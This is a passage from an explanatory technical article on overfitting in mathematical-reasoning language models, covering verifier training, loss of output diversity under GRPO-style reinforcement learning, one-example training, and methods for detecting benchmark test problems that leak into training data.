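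The effect was much milder when Chen and colleagues trained the same model on worked solutions. Between the first epoch and the fifth, test@1 rose from 4.3% to 9.9%. Test@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7% by the third epoch, then fell to 60.9%, a change not much larger than the measurement error. With their modified loss, test@64 reached 64.3% at the fifth epoch, but test@1 was only 7.8%. Chen and colleagues trained for five epochs and Cobbe and colleagues for a hundred, so the two results don't conflict, but they suggest that a short run on worked solutions does limited harm.

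Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning While Staying Curious* that training on long modern solutions also narrows what a model produces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three epochs on 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, collapsed during the run. This matters for later reinforcement learning because a model can be rewarded only for solutions it tries.

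Adding a reward for entropy to the loss did not solve the problem. It raised entropy from 0.31 to 0.36, but average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 48.5% to 48.1%. The extra uncertainty affected names and numbers, where the model should be confident, as well as words such as "alternatively" that open a new line of reasoning. When Wang and colleagues encouraged uncertainty mainly at points where the model was already uncertain, average accuracy rose to 51.0%.

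However, fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tested four models on three surveys and on CodeNet, a collection of computer programs. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the variety of the models' output closer to that of the target data, whether it had started too low or too high. A survey contains many people's answers to the same question, whereas GSM8K gives one solution to each problem. This could explain why variety survived with the surveys but shrank with GSM8K, though none of these experiments tests that directly.

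### Training a verifier

Cobbe and colleagues wanted varied solutions because they planned to choose among them. They trained a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a proposed solution is correct, in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a generator, the model that writes the solutions, for two epochs.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and each solution received a label of correct or incorrect according to its final answer alone.
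3. They trained a separate verifier on these solutions for one epoch.

For each new problem, the generator produced 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. When trained on the full training set, a 6-billion-weight generator and verifier did slightly better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion weights.

The two-epoch limit is based on the test@100 curve. Two epochs were enough for the generator to learn the basic skills, and after that its solutions began to lose variety. Longer training would probably also have left the verifier with few mistakes to learn from, because the generator wrote solutions to the same problems it had trained on and could have memorised the reference solutions.

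Verifiers can overfit too. With 7,500 training problems and 100 solutions to each, a verifier trains on 750,000 labelled solutions but only about 7,500 correct final answers. It can do well on the training set by memorising those answers and checking whether a solution ends in the right one, which doesn't help on new problems.

Cobbe and colleagues compared a verifier that gave one score at the end of a solution with a verifier that gave a score after every token. The end-of-solution verifier learned faster at first but soon showed signs of overfitting. The every-token verifier had a harder and noisier task, was still improving late in training, and finished ahead. They suggest that scoring every token pushes the model to judge the reasoning along the way. In the problem about Mara's pens, a verifier that scores only the finished solution can learn that 45 is right. A verifier that scores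 every token also has to rate "12 + 5" below "12 × 5", long before any 45 appears. (Dropout brought the end-of-solution verifier up to about the same level.)

The same reasoning explains why verifiers did not help on small training sets. Fewer problems mean fewer answers to store, and Cobbe and colleagues believe that the verifier memorised these answers before it learned to recognise sound reasoning. The 175-billion-weight verifiers needed fewer problems than the 6-billion-weight ones to beat ordinary fine-tuning.

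Even a good verifier of this kind may not check the mathematics closely. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers often relied on coarse signs of a bad solution. The 6-billion-weight verifier's results got worse when it chose from more than 400 solutions, apparently because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored highly.

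Many newer verifiers write out their reasoning before they judge a solution. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that generating N solutions and judging each one M times this way takes N(1 + M) long pieces of writing. For 100 solutions with one written judgement each, that is 200 pieces instead of 100. A verifier like Cobbe and colleagues' needs only one quick pass over each solution.

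The extra writing can help on harder problems. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), a verifier that reasons before judging, built on the small model Qwen3-4B, reached 79.0% on MATH-500 when choosing among 128 attempts, compared with 70.2% for a 7-billion-weight verifier that scores individual steps. On GSM8K, the step-scoring verifier led by 95.4% to 93.3%. Larger pools of attempts still hurt some verifiers. Math-Shepherd, another step-scoring model, fell from 43.1% to 39.3% on Chinese university entrance questions as the pool grew from 32 attempts to 128.

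### Training on bare answers

Cobbe and colleagues also trained the 6-billion-weight model to give final answers without the working. Its score on GSM8K dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

There are two likely reasons why a model fine-tuned on worked solutions overfits less than one fine-tuned on bare answers. A model that must answer immediately has to do every step of the calculation inside the network, and GSM8K problems take up to eight steps. A bare answer also gives the model much less to learn from. A worked solution shows that 12 was multiplied by 5 and why, but the number 45 could have come from almost any calculation, so memorising it is easier than learning the method. Chen and colleagues' results fit the second reason, since overconfidence grew much faster in the model trained on bare answers than in the one trained on worked solutions.

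Much stronger models still lose accuracy when they cannot write out their steps. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) began each model's answer for it and cut it off after 16 tokens, and 29 open models averaged only 23–25% on GSM8K. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model and the most accurate they tested, lost much less, scoring 6.1 percentage points lower on GSM8K and 16.0 lower on MATH-500 than when it wrote out its steps.

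The answers had to be cut off because asking for the answer alone often failed. The open models ran past 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K questions even when told to show no working. The two drops are not directly comparable, because Ariel and colleagues changed only how the models answered, while Cobbe and colleagues changed the training. Both drops show how much a model gains by writing down intermediate steps.

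### What fine-tuning stores

In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024), Kang, Setlur and colleagues tracked individual training problems while fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K and MATH. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The reference solution adds 24 to 48 and gets 72. A model that reaches 72 in its own words has solved the problem, but one that reproduces the reference solution token for token may only have memorised it.

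With some settings, the models reproduced nearly all of the training solutions by the end of training. Kang and colleagues therefore recorded how often a model solved each training problem before it began to copy the solution. The average closely matched the model's accuracy on test problems, explaining 88–97% of the variation in test accuracy between training runs and checkpoints. Final accuracy on the training problems predicted test accuracy poorly, since models with nearly perfect training scores differed widely on the test. Kang and colleagues chose the cut-off for "copying" that gave the best match, which somewhat overstates how close the match is, but a cut-off chosen from one to three runs also worked on the others.

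They also started the model's solution with a harmless phrase such as "First" or "We know that", which the reference solution did not contain. Accuracy on the training problems fell considerably, and it fell most on problems the model had not been able to solve before it memorised them. For those problems the model had only the memorised solution, while for others it also had a method.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, looked at the solution patterns that ordinary fine-tuning strengthens. They describe two recurring mistakes:

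- A model may apply a theorem without checking its premises. When asked whether Pythagoras' theorem applied to a triangle, models leaned towards yes if the question contained the words "right angle", even when the angle given was not 90 degrees.
- It may attach the conclusion to the wrong object. In a circle with centre O and a tangent AP touching it at A, the angle OAP is a right angle. Models recognised the link between tangents and right angles but also assigned 90 degrees to other angles, such as BAP, and ordinary fine-tuning made this worse.

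Both are memorised patterns: "tangent" calls up "90 degrees" whatever the figure looks like.

To reduce this overfitting, Peng and colleagues trained models on theorems instead of solved problems. Each entry gives a theorem, the conditions under which it holds, some examples and a counterexample in which one condition fails. Other entries chain several theorems together. The table shows the results on MATH-500.

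| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After training on theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% |

The smallest model's score fell 7.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning, and its errors changed as Peng and colleagues expected. Per 100 answers, mistakes about premises rose from 45.4 to 48.0, and conclusions attached to the wrong object rose from 46.8 to 58.6. Training on theorems reduced them to 43.0 and 42.2. But ordinary fine-tuning improved Mistral-7B and reduced both kinds of mistake in its answers. It also raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's score on another benchmark, LiveBench, from 35.6% to 45.4%.

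Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the error counts also depend on the length of the answers. On the competition benchmark Omni-Math, ordinary fine-tuning lengthened LLaMA-3.2-3B's average answer from 463 to 1,504 tokens. Some of the fine-tuned model's lower scores may come from long solutions that never reached a conclusion.

The gain from theorems is also hard to interpret because the theorem-trained models saw material that the original solutions did not contain. Peng and colleagues say that both kinds of training draw on the same knowledge, because the theorems come from the MATH training problems. But they produced the entries by giving a language model only the name of a theorem and instructing it to supply the conditions, examples and counterexample. Some of the resulting material was wrong. One published entry places a point D on side BC of a triangle and then has the line BD bisect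 the angle at B, which is impossible because BD runs along the side. It then draws a conclusion about the angle at A, the same kind of mistake that the method is meant to correct.

Theorem training doesn't always produce sound working either. In one published solution, a theorem-trained model solves (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³. It expands the right-hand side incorrectly and gets an equation that x = 5 does not satisfy. It then gives 5 as a root and ends with the correct roots, 3, 5 and 7. The model may have recalled them or found them from the original equation, but they do not follow from its written working.

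The language models in these comparisons have 3 to 8 billion weights, and all the results come from one group. Wang and colleagues' experiment is a strong counterexample to the general claim that ordinary fine-tuning makes models worse at mathematics. Their model improved from 50.1% to 85.8% on MATH-500, and it also improved on science questions outside its training topics. It had been pretrained on mathematics but had not yet learned to write long solutions, which its 46,000 training examples supplied. Peng and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions and explain their steps, so the models had less to learn from a few thousand short textbook solutions, and training on them could disrupt more of what the models had already learned.

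## Overfitting in reinforcement learning with checked answers

In reinforcement learning, a model has no written solution to copy and trains on solutions it wrote itself. As a result, it can become more reliable on problems it already solves while losing the rarer solutions it would need for others.

### One training step

Many of the experiments below use a procedure called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) with eight attempts per problem. As in the training step described earlier, each solution earns a reward of 1 or 0 for its final answer. GRPO then scores each solution against the rest of its group, and this score is called the advantage:

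advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and solutions with a negative one less likely. If one solution in eight is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right solution gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If seven are right, each of them gets 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem.

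This procedure favours the methods the model already uses most often. Suppose a model solves a problem by factoring in 30% of its attempts and by a clever substitution in 2%. Factoring will appear in 94% of groups of eight attempts and the substitution in only 15%. The update can reinforce only the solutions that appear, so factoring gains probability at almost every step. Since the probabilities of all solutions add up to 1, the others lose probability, including the substitution, which then appears even less often. The reward doesn't correct this, because both methods earn 1. The loss is harmless on this problem, but the model uses the same weights for every problem, and the substitution may be the only method that works on another one.

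### Twenty epochs on MATH

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 MATH training problems for 20 epochs, with eight attempts per problem. For the first five epochs, success on the training problems and accuracy on MATH-500 rose together. After that, success on the training problems rose further, from 68.69% to 77.06%, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%.

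This is mild overfitting, since accuracy on unseen problems stalled but did not fall. Much of the later training also went to problems from which the model had little left to learn. The share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of its eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3% during the run.

The damage showed up when the model had many attempts at harder problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues used OlympiadBench, which contains olympiad problems, and MinervaMath, which contains undergraduate-level questions in mathematics and science. Between epochs 5 and 20, average test@1 on the two benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while test@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3 for too long.

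### Why one success in eight is nearly enough

Chen, Zheng and colleagues use "overtraining" for updates on a problem whose contribution to the chosen score has already reached its ceiling. For test@256, this happens while the model's chance of solving the problem per attempt, p, is still low. The table applies the test@N formula to different values of p.

| p | Chance of at least one success in 256 attempts | Chance that eight training attempts all fail |
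|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 23% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 99.9998% | 66% |
| 0.125 | almost exactly 100% | 34% |

A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts has an estimated success rate p of about 1/8 per attempt. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is then 1 − (7/8)^256, or about 1 − 1.4 × 10^−15. Raising p further makes the model more reliable on a single attempt but can't noticeably improve test@256. At p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is only 0.23, so test@256 has room to improve on rarely solved problems, but a group of eight attempts at such a problem almost never contains a success.

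One success in eight attempts doesn't prove that p is 1/8, because a model can get lucky on a problem it hardly ever solves. To allow for this, Chen, Zheng and colleagues assumed that every value of p was equally likely beforehand and calculated the expected rate at which test@256 rises with p. This rate was 8.73 for a problem with no successes in eight attempts, 0.27 with one success, and less than 0.01 with more than one.

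They checked the argument by training models on subsets of the problems. When they updated only on problems with no success in eight attempts, test@256 on the harder benchmarks rose above that of the untrained model. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

They also followed individual problems. The untrained model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of the 976 held-out problems. After two epochs of ordinary training, the model solved 70 of these at least once, and after 20 epochs it solved 38. Over the full run, it also stopped solving 152 of the 711 problems that the untrained model had solved.

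Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model's ability hasn't changed and it solves a problem once in two sets of 256 attempts, that success is equally likely to fall in either set. If it solves the problem five times, all five successes would fall in a given set only about 3% of the time. At the end of training, 32 of the lost problems had been solved at least five times in the earlier set, but only three of the gained problems were solved at least five times in the later set. Among nearly a thousand problems, three such gains could be chance, so the evidence that training loses solutions is much stronger than the evidence that it adds them.

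### Where in a solution the variety disappears

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) looks for the point at which a trained model abandons its alternatives. It uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every correct answer. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with checked answers and gave it 320 attempts at each of 150 new puzzles. Between steps 50 and 275, its accuracy on a single attempt (test@1) rose from 5.1% to 28.5%. Over the same steps, the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 256 attempts (test@256) fell from 59.6% to 38.5%, and the share of all correct expressions that it found fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

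Zhou and Li then gave the model the opening of a solution, such as "4 ×", to complete. The trained model produced a correct solution with the chosen opening in 1.8% of attempts on its own and in 21.2% when given the opening. An earlier checkpoint reached only 11.3% when given the opening. Training had made the model better at finishing these solutions but much less likely to start them.

The lost openings can be partly recovered. Zhou and Li blended some of the trained model's later layers with the weights from step 50, and the blended model found 37% more of the correct expressions with no loss in test@1. They found a similar narrowing of the first calculation in models with 7 and 14 billion weights on six mathematics benchmarks, although on longer problems the later steps became a second bottleneck.

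### Remedies for problems the model never solves

Chen, Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called Bayesian boundary gating, which weights each problem by how much it could still add to the score. They set the weights for test@16, a compromise between testing with one attempt and with 256. A problem with no successes in eight attempts gets a weight of 6.0, and problems with one, two or three successes get 2.1, 0.66 and 0.19. The update skips problems with four or more successes.

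Under GRPO, a group of eight failures has no effect on the model. The remedy therefore uses rewards of +1 and −1 without comparing solutions within the group, so eight failures push the model away from all eight solutions. The table compares the untrained model, 20 epochs of the training method that the remedy builds on, and the same method with the remedy. Each cell gives test@1 and then test@256.

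| Benchmark | Untrained | Without gating | With gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% / 96.2% | 76.5% / 94.4% | 75.6% / 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% / 78.5% | 38.5% / 73.7% | 37.1% / 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% / 80.9% | 38.9% / 77.9% | 37.1% / 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% / 53.3% | 9.7% / 53.3% | 9.9% / 63.3% |

On three of the four benchmarks, the remedy returned test@256 roughly to its starting level but lowered test@1 by one or two points. The ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems out of 30, and each figure comes from a single training run. Stopping the ungated run after five epochs also recovered much of the loss.

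Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, treats the same problems in nearly the opposite way. Zhou traces the shrinkage to problems that the starting model solves in fewer than one attempt in ten, but often enough to succeed within 256 attempts. If a problem has a 1% chance of being solved per attempt, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and so give the model no guidance. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems keep changing the shared weights, so the model can lose the rare solution before it has been rewarded for it.

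Zhou's remedy first has the starting model try each problem eight times. Training proceeds as usual on problems it solves at least once, while on the rest a penalty keeps the model close to its original probabilities. In three training runs on olympiad-level problems, this beat ordinary GRPO on both test@1 and test@256. The other remedy pushes the model away from its failures instead of holding it in place, yet both preserved rare solutions, so it remains unclear which updates cause those solutions to be lost.

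### Training on a single problem

Overfitting should be worst when the training set contains only one problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem. In one run, the problem was about wind pressure on a sail, which varies with the area of the sail and the cube of the wind speed. Solving it requires the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the stored answer was 12.8.

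Training on a single problem about a sail raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems, including the sail problem, gave 75.2%. The model was solving the sail problem almost every time before step 100, but its average score on six benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. In a similar run with a geometry problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

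The model did eventually overfit. By step 1,860, after nearly two million attempts at the sail problem, its solutions to that problem mixed the correct calculation with long stretches of gibberish in several languages. At the same checkpoint it still wrote readable solutions to test problems, including the cubic equation from Peng and colleagues' example, for which it tried a different approach than it had earlier.

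Wang, Yang and colleagues' main explanation is that the model already had most of the ability. Before any training, 57.8% of its answers to the sail problem were 12.7 or 12.70, so it could learn very little mathematics from the problem. They ruled out grokking because removing weight decay made almost no difference.

The model kept improving even after nearly every attempt was right, which is puzzling because the advantages should then be close to zero. Their training included an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output, and this variety produced an occasional wrong answer. A single wrong answer among eight attempts gets a large negative advantage. They hypothesise that training on the solved problem then penalised new ways of writing that led to a wrong answer. Without the bonus, the model improved little after about step 150.

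Much of the gain, however, came from the model presenting its answers better. The untrained model put its final answer in the required box on only 60% of MATH-500 problems, and up to about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. When Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded it for using the box, whether or not the answer was right, its accuracy reached about 65%. The entropy bonus with no reward brought accuracy to 63.4%. Rewarding correct answers to the sail problem raised accuracy only about seven points more than rewarding use of the box did.

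Two of their comparisons suggest the same thing. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which rarely repeated itself, rose only from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 51.0% to 75.4% when they put the sail problem and a solution in its prompt, with no training, compared with 79.2% after training.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues later made the same point about short training runs, including runs with other very weak signals such as random rewards. They attribute part of the gains to better instruction following and clearer answers. Their evaluation accepted a response if any boxed expression in it was correct, which raised the untrained model's scores on every benchmark. The remaining seven points are harder to explain this way. Training on a simplified problem that asked only for the cube root of 2,048 did no better than the reward for the box, which suggests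 that working through a longer problem helps.

### New ability or sharper use of the old

If training on one problem can help so much, reinforcement learning may mostly make a model better at using what it learned in pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this view. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning across several model families, benchmarks and training procedures. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On MinervaMath, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

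On AIME 2024, the untrained model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The untrained model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They also read the untrained model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the overlap.

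Raising the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly. Making the trained model's output as varied as the untrained model's also helped a little but did not close the gap. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every number of attempts.

The 2026 replies accept most of these measurements but dispute the conclusion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers test@256 whether or not the model learns anything new, so a fall in the total can't show that it learned nothing. That is logically right, but their own count of gained and lost problems shows only a small gain.

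*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the stronger argument that a model can become able to solve new problems just by getting more reliable at skills it already has. The chance of finishing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It then succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts, and has only a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its reliability to 95% per step, without teaching it any new kind of step, it succeeds in 13% of attempts and is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256.

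*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the sharpening explanation with evidence from inside the network. Training improved the model's answers by changing its final output probabilities, not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, respond to Yue and colleagues with a different training method. They trained five models for three rounds each. In each round, they measured which problems the model could solve in 256 attempts, briefly fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, and then ran GRPO. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered test@256 by an average of 0.5 points, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points over the untrained models.

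This shows that training which includes reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves. It doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a teacher's solutions could do so. Whether the model gains new ability depends on the definition. Improving its existing skills can be enough to solve problems that the starting model failed in 256 attempts, but these experiments give little evidence that reinforcement learning, without outside help, finds methods that the starting model never uses.

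Scale is the main reason for caution. Chen, Zheng and colleagues' 20-epoch run used about 1.1 million attempts, while Reflection AI generated more than 100 million for Beam. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger runs would eventually overtake the starting model.

### Stress tests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, then gave both the test. With reinforcement learning, the two copies scored almost the same. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 68.8% on MATH before training, 74.8% after training on the training problems and 74.4% after training on the test problems. With fine-tuning on answers alone, the scores were 23.6% and 64.2%.

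They conclude that keeping test problems out of training no longer makes a benchmark a good measure of generalisation. A simpler explanation is that five epochs of reinforcement learning may have stored very little about individual problems, since otherwise training on the test itself should have helped. This would fit the popular claim that fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises.

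Their results by difficulty show more overfitting than that average suggests. They trained the same model only on the hardest of five levels of MATH problems. Its accuracy on those training problems rose from 52.0% to 64.0%. On 40 unseen problems of the same level it rose from 50.0% to 52.5%, which is one problem. (They picked the saved versions of the model separately for the two tests, so the comparison is rough.)

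To test how far a gain spreads, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on five sets of 80 problems, each further in meaning from the training problems than the last. Accuracy rose by 17.5 points on the nearest set, hardly changed on the next two and fell by 2.5 points on the farthest. That fall amounts to only two problems, so it is weak evidence for their claim that narrow training does harm. The evidence that the gain fades with distance is much stronger.

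Chen, Zhang and colleagues also rewrote MATH problems around invented rules. One problem defined the number of divisors of 12 = 2² × 3 as (2 + 1) + (1 + 1), which is 5, but the model multiplied as usual and answered 6. They call this recitation. The model with 7 billion weights solved 74.8% of the ordinary problems and 41.2% of the rewritten ones, and a smaller model solved 64.2% and 36.0%. The researchers don't report how the models did on the rewritten problems before reinforcement learning, so the tendency to apply the usual rule may come entirely from pretraining.

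## Test problems that leak into training data, and how leaks are detected

Chen, Zhang and colleagues put test problems into a model's training data on purpose, but most leaks are accidental. Researchers who suspect a leak can search the training text, but few developers publish it. Without it, researchers have to look for signs of the leak in the model's behaviour.

### How test problems get into training data

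Pretraining text comes mostly from the web, where benchmark problems are easy to find. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched 46 terabytes of such text for benchmark problems and looked at where the matches came from. Some benchmarks, such as AIME, use problems that were already on the web. Other tests and online quizzes reuse benchmark problems, including some from GSM8K, and papers and blogs print single problems as examples.

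Test problems can leak into training data without being copied exactly. A website may reword a problem, and developers often have a language model write new training problems based on existing ones. If an existing problem comes from a test set, the training data will contain a close variant of it. Ordinary training problems can also be too similar to the test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models acknowledges possible contamination because the training and validation sets of MATH are so similar. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that developers may deliberately add benchmark problems to their training data to climb the leaderboards.

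### Searching the training text

Anyone who has the training text can search it for the test problems. Xu and colleagues take every 50-character stretch of a problem, starting a new stretch at each word, and calculate:

η = stretches that appear somewhere in the text / all stretches in the problem

They call a problem clean if η is below 20%, suspicious if it is from 20% to just under 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or above. The table gives the share of dirty problems in two collections of training text and two web crawls from early 2025.

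| Benchmark | The Pile (text to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (text to 2022) | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (1,000 problems) | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| MATH-500 | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

The first of the two 2025 crawls contained 3 of the MATH-500 problems and the second contained 39, so finding no leaks in one crawl is weak evidence that a training set built from many crawls has none.

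Across the 24 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues checked, 58% of the problems flagged as contaminated in the first 2025 crawl appeared together with the answer, exactly as in the benchmark. Another 30% appeared without the answer. About 3% were false alarms, usually very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a line in an unrelated dialogue.

The search misses copies with small changes. A 200-character problem with words of about five letters gives 26 stretches. Changing one character in the middle breaks 8 of them and lowers η to 69%, so the problem no longer counts as dirty. Changing three characters, 50 apart, breaks 25 of the 26, and the problem counts as clean. The search doesn't find rephrased problems at all. Software that looks for rephrased copies exists, but *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) notes that it also needs the training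 data.

### Comparing likelihoods

A researcher who doesn't have the training text can still look for leaks, because training lowers a model's loss on the text it uses. The researcher needs the model's token probabilities and a set of reference problems that can't have been in the training text. The researcher then calculates the loss on each suspect problem and each reference problem, and checks whether the suspect problems have lower losses.

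Leak detection tests are usually judged by AUROC, the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen leaked problem as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect test gives 100%. One test, Min-K%, averages over only the least likely tokens in a text, because a text the model hasn't seen usually contains a few words to which it assigns very low probability. Another, LiRA, compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model.

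The test fails when the reference problems differ from the suspect ones in some way other than leakage. A benchmark's problems may be easier for a model to predict because their wording is plainer or their topics are more familiar. For many commercial models, the probabilities aren't available at all.

### The order of a test set

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, detect leaks without reference problems by comparing the probability a model assigns to a test set in its published order with the probability it assigns to the same set shuffled. If a model was never trained on GSM8K, it should not favour an order in which problem 17 follows problem 16. A model may assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one if the published file appeared several times in its training data.

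In the simplest version, the researcher joins the problems into one long text, gets the model's log-probability for it, and repeats this with many random orders:

p = (shuffled orders more likely than the published one + 1) / (shuffled orders + 1)

A small p-value is evidence of a leak, but with 100 shuffles it can't fall below 1/101, or about 0.01. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the test set into 50 pieces, compare the published order with the average shuffled order in each piece, and test whether the average difference is above zero. This test can give far smaller p-values.

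To see how sensitive the test was, they trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on text that contained ten test sets, each copied between 1 and 100 times. The refined version gave a p below 10⁻¹⁰ for every set with at least 10 copies. It detected none of the three sets with a single copy, and its detection threshold was around four copies. They also tried it on GSM8K with models available in 2023 and found no sign of a leak. The p for LLaMA 2 7B, for example, was 0.59.

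The guarantee against false alarms is valuable, but the test only detects verbatim copies in the original order. It cannot detect problems that websites repost one at a time, or problems in a training set that the developer has shuffled, because the original order is lost. It also requires a test set whose order is arbitrary. AIME questions run roughly from easy to hard, so even a model that has never seen them could assign a higher probability to the published order.

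### Completing a truncated problem

The most direct test is to cut a problem short and have the model continue it, which requires neither the training data nor the model's probabilities. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, always taking the most probable next token. They counted how often the model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly, and how often its continuation contained the right answer.

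One MATH-500 problem asks how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen completed the question word for word, worked through it and correctly answered 7. Llama produced a different question, about divisors.

The table gives their results on all of MATH-500. "Base" marks a Qwen3 model that has only been through pretraining.

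| Model | Rest of problem reproduced exactly, given 80% / 60% / 40% | Right answer, given 100% / 80% / 60% / 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8 / 54.6 / 39.2% | 72.2 / 63.8 / 53.6 / 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2 / 21.2 / 8.2% | 67.6 / 49.6 / 30.8 / 18.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 / 21.8 / 9.4% | 68.0 / 47.8 / 31.4 / 16.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.0 / 32.0 / 18.6% | 70.8 / 53.8 / 42.6 / 26.2% |
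| Qwen3-14B-Base | 56.4 / 43.6 / 27.4% | 74.0 / 62.2 / 49.6 / 32.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.8 / 7.4 / 0.8% | 74.0 / 44.6 / 24.8 / 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 / 3.8 / 0.6% | 1.6 / 2.0 / 2.4 / 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | not reported | 43.6 / 24.8 / 15.0 / 7.4% |

Benchmarks newer than the model served as controls. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text for 6 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, but for none in the two controls, AIME 2025 and the 100-problem May 2025 version of LiveMathBench. It did so for only one of the 272 problems in MinervaMath, which is older than the model, so models don't necessarily memorise older benchmarks.

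The figures for 60% and 40% are more informative than those for 80%, because the last fifth of a problem is often a stock phrase that a model can guess. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the last fifth of 5 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, which it can't have memorised.

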